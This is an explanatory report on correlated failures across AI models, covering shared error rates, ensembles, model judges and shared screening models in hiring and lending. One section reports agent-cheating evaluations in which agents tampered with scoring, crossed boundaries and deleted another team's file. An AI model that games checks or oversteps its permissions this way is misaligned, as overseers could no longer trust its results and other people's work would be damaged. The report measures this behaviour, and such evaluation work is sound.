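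Fast repairs make that target easier to reach. Suppose the shared component still fails once in 1,000 days, but the provider repairs it in three hours instead of a day. If damage is proportional to time, the joint failure's contribution falls from 10 to 1.25 and the total from 11.7 to about 2.95. If the better model also halves each application's own faults, the total falls to 1.9, and sharing is narrowly the better choice. But the channel that delivers repairs can also deliver a bad update to everyone. The Zurich and St. Gallen researchers cite the faulty update to non-AI security software that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024.

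An individual company has little reason to do this calculation. Suppose it can replace its own model, which fails on 1% of days, with a shared one that fails on 0.5%. Switching halves its failures, so it is the sensible choice. But if all 100 companies switch, and a tenth of the remaining risk is shared, expected damage across the group rises from 1.99 to 5.65, because a shared failure hits all of them on the same day.

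## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A company that doesn't want to fail whenever its competitors do could add a second model from another provider. This protects it against wrong answers only if the second model is right when the first is wrong, but models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

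### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the results of two public rankings that give many models the same multiple-choice questions. The ranking run by the company Hugging Face had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

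When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If models picked among the wrong options at random, the figures would be 12.7% and 33%, since most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options and HELM questions have three. Every pair of models agreed more often than chance on the Hugging Face questions, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

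Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, after allowing for accuracy. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost no protection against wrong answers.

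Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because test writers include tempting wrong answers. People who don't know the capital of Australia will probably choose Sydney over Perth or Darwin without copying from each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was tempting.

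### An adjustment for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that counts all agreement and then subtracts what accuracy alone would produce. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement on a question is found by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the products. This treats a model that gives two answers 51% and 49% as nearly the same as one that gives them 49% and 51%, although their first choices differ. The expected agreement is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer and *k* is the number of options. The first term covers agreement on right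 answers, and the second covers agreement on wrong ones if each model spreads its errors evenly.

If two models were each 80% accurate on questions with four options and answered independently, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would make the same mistake on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, that is 9.7 points above the expected level, out of a possible 34.7, so CAPA is 9.7/34.7, or about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 would mean the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 would mean they always agree.

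Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands. More accurate models can still fail together less often, because each makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. They are both wrong on about 13% of questions, and the second model is right on 56% of the questions that the first gets wrong. If better versions are each wrong on 10% with a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on 5.5%, but the second model is right on 45% of the first one's errors, so it is less useful as a check.

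The similarity also affects how models grade other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of others, and each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For instance, one of Alibaba's Qwen models passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from a Llama model that had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Using a judge from another company reduces this problem only if the judge makes different mistakes from the model it grades.

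### Two unrelated models and fifty hard questions

Neither study's baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models take a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each model has a 10% chance of getting each easy question wrong and a 50% chance for each hard one. On any given question, the two models' results are independent.

Suppose two models take a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each model has a 10% chance of getting an easy question wrong and a 50% chance of getting a hard one wrong, independently of the other model. Each gets 30 questions wrong on average. From that average alone, we would expect both to fail on 9 questions (100 × 30% × 30%). They both fail on 13 on average, made up of 0.5 easy questions (50 × 10% × 10%) and 12.5 hard ones (50 × 50% × 50%). Their errors have a correlation of 0.19, although the models have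 nothing in common except the test.

The 9 and the 13 come from different null models, that is, different assumptions about how often independent models would fail together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much the choice matters. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so this is partly a researcher's criticism of his own earlier method.) They took their second null model from item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. In it, the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

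Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ).

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is higher for easier items, and *a*ᵢ determines how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. A computer fits these values to the whole table of right and wrong answers. Jo and colleagues then subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and checked whether the remainders of two models were correlated. On a hard question in the example, a failure leaves −0.5 and a success leaves +0.5. The remainders of two unrelated models have the same sign half the time, so their correlation is zero.

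Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so their method could also estimate how tempting each wrong option was. When they applied it to the data Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess agreement disappeared. Some pairs of HELM models went from a strongly positive correlation to a slightly negative one. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty but concluded that it was not a significant cause of their trend, because similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' test is more demanding because it estimates the difficulty of every item.

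### How the choice of models changes the answer

The newer method also has a weakness, because it estimates difficulty from the same models that it compares. If a training error made every OpenAI model misread a certain kind of question, testing only OpenAI models would make those questions look hard and hide the shared defect. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the remaining correlations looked like noise, but correlations among those models appeared as they added other companies' models. The same happened with simple statistical programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty programs of the same type seemed unrelated until the comparison included other types.

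The correlations on HELM may therefore be low because the models fail independently once difficulty is taken into account, or because the collection is too uniform to reveal what they share. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is correct.

They also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any correlation. With *m* models, there are 2ᵐ possible patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. The null model can treat each pattern as its own type of question, on which every model's chance of success is either 0 or 1. Once the type is known, one model's result gives no further information about another's, so the models count as independent. For two identical copies of a model, this amounts to calling every question they get wrong "hard", which fits the results perfectly but leaves out that the models are copies.

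Researchers therefore have to decide, before they look at the results, which causes of agreement to set aside. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable null models and investigating where they disagree. They did this for the Hugging Face data by allowing models to have two kinds of ability. The models fell into two clusters, which roughly matched the models' makers and families and didn't correspond to strength in different subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that some agreement in this collection comes from shared origins.

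*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) made a larger comparison, using the answers of 395 models to 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was almost zero (−0.018). Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to include. By the theorem just described, a correlation near zero also can't prove that the models are independent.

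Zinner then put 1,500 new questions to ten model services. After the adjustment, a small dependence remained between models of different families (0.068, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093). When he grouped models by the questions they failed, the groups barely matched the models' developers. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the match was 0.012 in the large collection and −0.071 among the ten services. The number of suppliers a company uses is therefore a poor measure of how many independent models it has.

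His study also found a much stronger effect when he gave the models severely conflicting instructions, which raised joint failures 4.3-fold. Milder shared errors, such as the same piece of false evidence, had no clear effect on current models. Two products that use different models could therefore fail together if both took their instructions from the same faulty template.

### What a change of supplier can fix

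When models make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for all of them, the people who rely on the models still get wrong answers to the same questions. The cause mainly affects the remedy. Suppose the electricity supplier runs its chatbot and its backup on the same model, which gets 30 of the 100 questions in the example wrong. If the two always give the same answers, they fail together on all 30. Replacing the backup's model with an unrelated one of equal accuracy reduces the joint failures to 13. Replacing it again with another unrelated model of the same kind doesn't reduce them further, because those 13 come from the hard questions.

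So 17 of the 30 joint failures came from sharing a model. Using a different model would prevent those but not the other 13, which came from hard questions. If those questions are about this winter's disconnection rules, the software firm could include the rules with each request. If that lowered each model's error rate on hard questions from 50% to 20%, joint failures would fall from 13 to 2.5. The supplier could also pass such questions to its staff.

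A policy that spread a market's customers among more providers would reduce the joint failures that come from sharing a model, but not those that happen because a question is hard for every model. If the adjusted results are right, people who blame market concentration for every shared mistake overestimate how much competition would help. But those results come from comparing different models, so they don't weaken the case against putting a hundred applications on a single model, where adding a second would still make a large difference.

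### Votes and panels of models

Some developers try to reduce errors by combining the outputs of several models, called an ensemble, into one decision. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the limit of this approach with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so neither a vote among the models nor a program that chose which one to trust could score above 94.8%.

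The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. Ordinary difficulty, as in the 100-question example, can't explain the result either, because each model there had at least an even chance of getting each question right, so 67 unrelated models would practically never all fail. Chen's result is possible only if there are some problems that almost every model gets wrong almost every time. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 such problems (the interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%), and it would be lower if the answer key was wrong on a few of them.

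Voting can even increase errors on hard questions. If three independent models each have a 60% chance of being wrong, and those that are wrong all choose the same tempting answer, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. On the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. A majority can also do worse than the best model because weaker models' votes count just as much.

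*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models acting as judges was worth only about 2.2 independent votes, because the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

Combining several models' answers still helps when the models are well chosen. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by running their answers to open-ended prompts through a compression program. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than compressed separately, they share a lot of structure. Tieman and Markou used this measure to select the most varied groups of five models, then tested them on unrelated questions. Under majority vote,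 these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar ability.

Combining models has helped more in programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions of AI-written software cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In a second study it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent. An ensemble is therefore worth having for some tasks, but a company that estimates the risk by multiplying its models' error rates together will greatly underestimate it.

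### Forecasts and fine-tuned models

The highest error correlation between well-known rival models comes from forecasting. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that already had an answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

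The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of a shared defect than it looks, because Spiro did not adjust for how hard the questions were. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1. A surprising event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The shared tendency towards "yes" is better evidence that the models have something in common.

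A similar problem affects one of the results from Kim and colleagues. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. The models' differences from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. But if a human rater was unusually harsh on one résumé, all the models would appear too generous on it.

Developers often fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on examples of their own task. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, tested whether a base model's weaknesses remain after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight small language models on each of four tasks, such as judging the mood of financial news or the emotion in a tweet. A base model that led to more errors on one task tended to lead to more on the others,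 though the link was weaker for sorting news articles by subject.

This is direct evidence that the choice of base model affects several products. But Li and colleagues compared average error rates across tasks, so they didn't show that two products fail at the same moment or for the same reason. They also used small models that they deliberately left unoptimised, and they caution that their conclusions apply only to the models and data they tested.

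### Large differences in behaviour

Models can differ much more in how they behave than in what they know. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheated if, for example, it tampered with the scoring or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

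In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Rates also varied among models from the same provider, as two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%.

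These rates don't show whether models cheat in the same scenarios, but they set upper and lower bounds on how often two models both cheat. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash can't both cheat in more than 0.8% of paired runs, however similar they are. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash must both cheat in at least 13.7%, because their rates add up to 113.7%. Switching to a model that rarely cheats therefore helps even if the old model also cheats in those few cases. But a model that rarely cheats on one test may cheat more often on another. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

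Low error rates can matter more than variety for factual mistakes too. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 downloadable models and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false statement, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgements from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would gain far more by finding an accurate pair than by insisting on models from different families.

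Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share a mistake, because the two statements can't both be true. The check misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

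### Whether people fail on the same questions

A human reviewer used in place of a second model may still share some of the first model's mistakes, because models learn from what people write. Before ChatGPT came out, the pattern of human forecasters' errors across five subjects already resembled that of Spiro's three models (a correlation of 0.87, though five subjects are very few). *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate.

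On some tasks, people and models struggle with many of the same questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that asked for the most likely explanation of something. The share of models that solved a problem correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who solved it. People got 84.6% right on problems that at least three-quarters of the models solved, but 48.7% on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. People scored about 79% overall, so a human reviewer would catch many of the models' errors on such problems, but fewer than you would expect from that score.

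Other tasks produce nearly the opposite pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematical and language problems and best on questions about images, while models did best on mathematics and worst on images. Models had particular trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that models of similar ability overlapped moderately in which questions they could answer from a collection of documents, whereas people and AI agents solved different ones. When a model reads an electricity meter from a photograph, a person may therefore be a better check on it than a second model.

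The best models can also succeed where people fail. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on items that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Models can also miss ordinary questions that most people answer correctly. On one Japanese quiz question in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

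These studies compare people and models that work separately, but a reviewer usually sees the model's answer first, and a fluent wrong answer may persuade someone who would have answered correctly alone. A company that wants an independent human check could have the reviewer answer a sample of cases before seeing the model's answers.

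## What happens when many employers use the same model

Mistakes matter more when several employers make them about the same person. A candidate rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps only if the second employer judges her differently. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates. If they all reject different people, six candidates have one rejection each and everyone can still get an offer. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers, even though each company's error rate is still 20%. Researchers call this second outcome systemic exclusion, meaning rejection by every decision-maker in a market.

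The employers can lose too, because a shared model may lead them to overlook the same good people.

### How two firms can lose by adopting better software

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed a market with two firms that each hire one person. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can get its ranking from its own recruiter or from a vendor's software. The software is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make independent mistakes.

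Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the software does so 60% of the time. (These figures follow from the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. It divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number for every pair of candidates in the wrong order, here 2 for the recruiters and about 2.17 for the software.)

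If both firms use their recruiters, each hires someone worth about $124,100 on average. If one firm buys the software, its average rises to $127,700, while its rival's falls to $122,900 because the better candidates are more often gone. The rival can then raise its average to $123,600 by buying the software too, but this lowers the first firm's average to the same amount. Both firms end up about half a percent worse off than they were with their recruiters, and neither can gain by switching back alone.

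The trouble lies with the firm that hires second. With a shared list, it gets the software's second choice. With independent lists, it often finds its own first choice still available, and that person tends to be better than the runner-up on either list. Kleinberg and Raghavan write this condition as

E[*π*₁ − *π*₂ | *π*₁ ≠ *σ*₁] > 0,

where *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the values of the first and second candidates on one list, and *σ*₁ is the value of the first candidate on an independent list of equal accuracy. Their other condition is that a firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. They proved that when both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate software that each firm will choose whatever the other does, but that leaves the two of them worse off in total.

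The theorem doesn't imply that most software has this effect. In the example, the firms fall into the trap only if the software puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is less accurate, at least one firm has no reason to buy it, and if it is more accurate, both gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another case with three candidates, and of about 0.2% in one with three firms. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing the software made no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. So a more accurate tool can make hiring worse overall, but there is little reason to expect a large loss from this mechanism.

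### Counting the people whom every system fails

The quality of the people hired says nothing about who gets left out. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how far failures fall on the same individuals:

*H* = (observed share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if failures were independent).

The expected share is the product of the systems' failure rates. If three employers each reject half of their applicants and their decisions are independent, 12.5% of people who apply to all three will be rejected by all three. If 25% actually are, *H* is 2.

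A high *H* doesn't necessarily mean that many people suffer. If three systems all fail the same 1% of people, *H* is 10,000. If three employers all reject the same half of their applicants, *H* is only 4. *H* also doesn't account for some cases being harder than others.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether shared components raise *H*. They trained sets of simple models on records such as German credit contracts and American census data. The models in each set learned either from the same records or from separate records drawn from the same source. Sets trained on the same records generally had a higher *H*, but their error rates were almost identical to the others', so a company that checked only accuracy would not notice the increase. The difference in *H* shrank as the amount of data grew.

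Shared foundation models gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on images and captions, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. To their surprise, these adaptations failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch on the photographs alone. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training kept its adaptations from doing so.

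The results for RoBERTa, a language model, were closer to what the researchers had expected. Failures were most alike when the researchers left all of the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. But a method that changed less than 0.1% of the weights gave about the same *H* as retraining all of them, so the proportion of weights two products share poorly predicts how often they fail together. Both models are small by today's standards. Many companies now give a hosted model written instructions instead of training it, and these experiments didn't cover that approach.

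Toups and colleagues used the same idea to audit commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They had test results from 2020 to 2022 on 11 datasets, with three competing systems for each task: recognising spoken commands, reading the emotion in a face, or judging whether a text is positive. On one set of spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%, so *H* was nearly 5. Joint failures were also more common than they would be with independent errors on the other ten datasets.

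Improvements to one system rarely helped the people its competitors also failed. Mistakes shared with competitors made up 27% of those an improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. In one case, Amazon's system corrected 78 mistakes that its two rivals also made, but made 78 new ones that they shared.

These results are weak evidence about foundation models. Each system did one narrow job, and Toups and colleagues knew too little about how the companies had built them to test whether shared components caused the joint failures. Some of the joint failures probably happened because the cases were hard. Independent systems would produce similar results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for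 a person.

People's decisions can also be alike. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions, and the doctors' results were even more alike than the models'. But on the darkest skin, both models failed on the same picture 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so slightly less often. The doctors showed no such difference.

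### Four million real job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose online games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. Between December 2018 and December 2022, almost 3.4 million people sent about 4.2 million applications through pymetrics to 156 employers. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players by their game results. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average. Employers probably rejected most of the others without human review, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

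Ten percent of the people who applied for four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues took that into account and still found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than independent decisions would predict, however many applications they made.

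Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers, although 42 of the models served more than one. But the models shared data, because Pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. One poor performance could therefore hurt that person's applications to every employer that used the service during that time.

For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of invented applicants who heard back from nobody was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies had made their decisions independently. They suggest that the extra exclusion at pymetrics may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

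This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues deliberately made their applications about equally attractive, apart from details such as the name, so the companies had few common reasons to prefer one over another. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers that didn't share a model would still reject some of the same people. Unsuccessful applicants also keep applying, so people with ten applications may be weaker candidates than people with one. The pymetrics records show that some people failed with every employer they tried, but not how many would have failed with all of them if each employer had used a different vendor.

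Applying for more jobs makes it less likely that someone will be rejected everywhere. When Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 of its applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. But nobody applies for every job. In a more realistic simulation, people applied for jobs that shared some applicants with the jobs they had actually chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

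The records also show that a vendor's overall average can hide unequal treatment. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies an American rule of thumb that a group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. But when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions failed this test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

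### Language models in a simulated job market

The pymetrics models scored applicants' gameplay and were not foundation models. Kim and colleagues studied language models by simulating a job market with résumé ratings they had collected from 20 models. Every firm in a market had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of the applicants on its list.

If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of applicants, chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get none. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none, so variety prevented most of the exclusion even though the models made many of the same mistakes. Exclusion was slightly higher when all the models came from one company, or when only each company's newest model was used, but it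 was still far lower than with a single model.

The 20% figure doesn't measure harm, because some of the résumés were a poor fit for the job and good recruiters would have agreed about those too. The firms were also more alike than real employers because their job descriptions were identical.

Kim and colleagues then fixed the number of jobs by simulating 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, so 30 people went without work however the firms ranked the applicants. Those who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better when every firm used the same model. When firms share one ranking, an applicant near the top gets offers from many firms and can choose among them, whereas different rankings spread the offers across more people and give each less choice. Peng and Garg, who also worked on the simulation, had predicted this in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024).

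A shared model also gave people with the time and money to send many applications less of an advantage. When firms ranked people at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as one who sent a single application. When all firms used the same model, she was only about twice as likely.

In the markets with language models, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest models from several companies, even though the mistakes of these models were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Accuracy mattered more than variety in this market. But this result is tentative because Kim and colleagues judged the quality of the hires by their own ratings of just 30 résumés for 15 jobs.

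### Whether a shared model leaves more people without work

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study and both earlier studies of shared failure, has developed the moral case against monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises her argument. If every firm screens out the same people, no human ever considers them. They could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to someone else. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

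Hedden and Raghavan object that getting past the screening is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, and that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 analysis of competing firms.) They illustrate this with two firms that each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, with Firm 1 choosing first.

Under monoculture, the shared model can rank the candidates in six ways, and C comes last in two of them. Under polyculture, each firm has its own ranking, so there are 36 possible pairs. C goes without a job if Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 prefers B to C (three of its six), which happens in six pairs. Swapping A and B gives another six. C is therefore jobless in 2 of 6 cases under monoculture and 12 of 36 under polyculture, which is one third either way.

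The example treats every ranking as equally likely. With three interchangeable candidates and two jobs, any system leaves each of them jobless a third of the time, so the result doesn't depend on how the models work. Suppose instead that one model misreads C's unusual career and always ranks her last. If both firms use it, she never gets a job. If one firm switches to a model that ranks people at random, and the firms hire in a random order, she gets a job 42% of the time, though one of the three candidates is still left without work.

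Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture and polyculture may exclude different people, but they doubt that monoculture is generally worse for any social group. A single biased model could shut out a whole group, but a group can also lose out under polyculture even if no firm ranks its members last. For example, a person ranked second by every firm gets no job if each firm has a different first choice. They add that a decent model would take account of new qualifications and recent work, so the same people need not come last every year.

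They also argue that bias is easier to find in one model than in many. The pymetrics records support this only in part. Outside researchers could measure the unequal treatment, but only after they got access to the data and analysed each position separately.

The assumption of a fixed number of jobs is reasonable for hiring, though not exact. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that some posts may go unfilled when firms all pursue the same few candidates. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who expects monoculture to cause mass unemployment, but a weaker one to an applicant like C, who cares more about why she is always out of work than about how many people are.

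### Loans

Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to credit because lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. But a bank that approves everyone above a certain score doesn't make a fixed number of loans, and if it finds more good borrowers, it can often raise more money to lend to them. Hedden and Raghavan concede the same point about jobs, that more people would find work under polyculture if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score.

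Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to the same five banks, and each bank's model wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the models make independent mistakes, about 32 people get no loan. If all the banks use the same model, 20,000 get none. The difference disappears if the banks can fund only 80,000 loans in total, because then 20,000 people go without in either case.

Using different models also leads to more bad loans. Suppose each model wrongly approves 10% of the people who will default. With one shared model, 10% of them get a loan. With five independent models, 41% find at least one bank that will lend to them, and some of those borrowers would have been better off refused. Real models would fall between these two cases because they share many mistakes. A shared model can therefore shut more people out of credit than out of work, but whether this does harm overall depends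 on how many of them would have repaid.

We can't tell from the experiment with German credit records how large the effect is in practice. One model predicted whether a loan was a good risk and the other predicted whether it was for more than a certain amount, so a person whom both models got wrong had not been refused twice.

### Pooling what the firms know

Hedden and Raghavan concede that monoculture can waste information. Fifty recruiters who form their own opinions know more together than a single model that is only as good as each recruiter. In Peng and Garg's theory, as the number of firms with independent models grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%. This holds only if very large errors are rare. If they are common enough, the highest score a candidate gets from any firm mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes no better than choosing candidates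 at random.

A shared system may also stop learning. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past a good candidate, the platform may stop showing her to others, and then it gets no evidence that it was wrong. Under polyculture, where employers use different systems, another system may still show her to recruiters. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, in which each firm always took whoever looked best so far. Firms that started with separate information made better hires than firms that started with the same information.

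A platform can reduce this problem by deliberately showing recruiters candidates whose estimated quality is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite research using a large American company's hiring records, in which an algorithm that favoured such candidates chose a more diverse group than algorithms that picked those with the highest estimates. But each recruiter wants the best candidate now and has little reason to take a chance for the benefit of later users. Even so, LinkedIn and other large platforms already show recruiters some of these candidates on purpose.

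Hedden and Raghavan's main remedy is an ensemble, in which every firm uses the average score from all the firms' models. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble led to the best hires, separate models to slightly worse ones, and an ordinary shared model to noticeably worse ones still. Each firm's estimate of a candidate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces that to 0.5/√10, or about 0.16, whereas a firm with its own model uses only one of the ten.

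Real models don't make independent errors. If the errors of *n* models have a correlation of *ρ*, the error of their average is

0.5 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce the error to 0.37 instead of 0.16, and no number of similar models could reduce it below 0.35. Correlation also weakens the case for polyculture, the other alternative to an ordinary shared model, because separate models then add less new information to the market.

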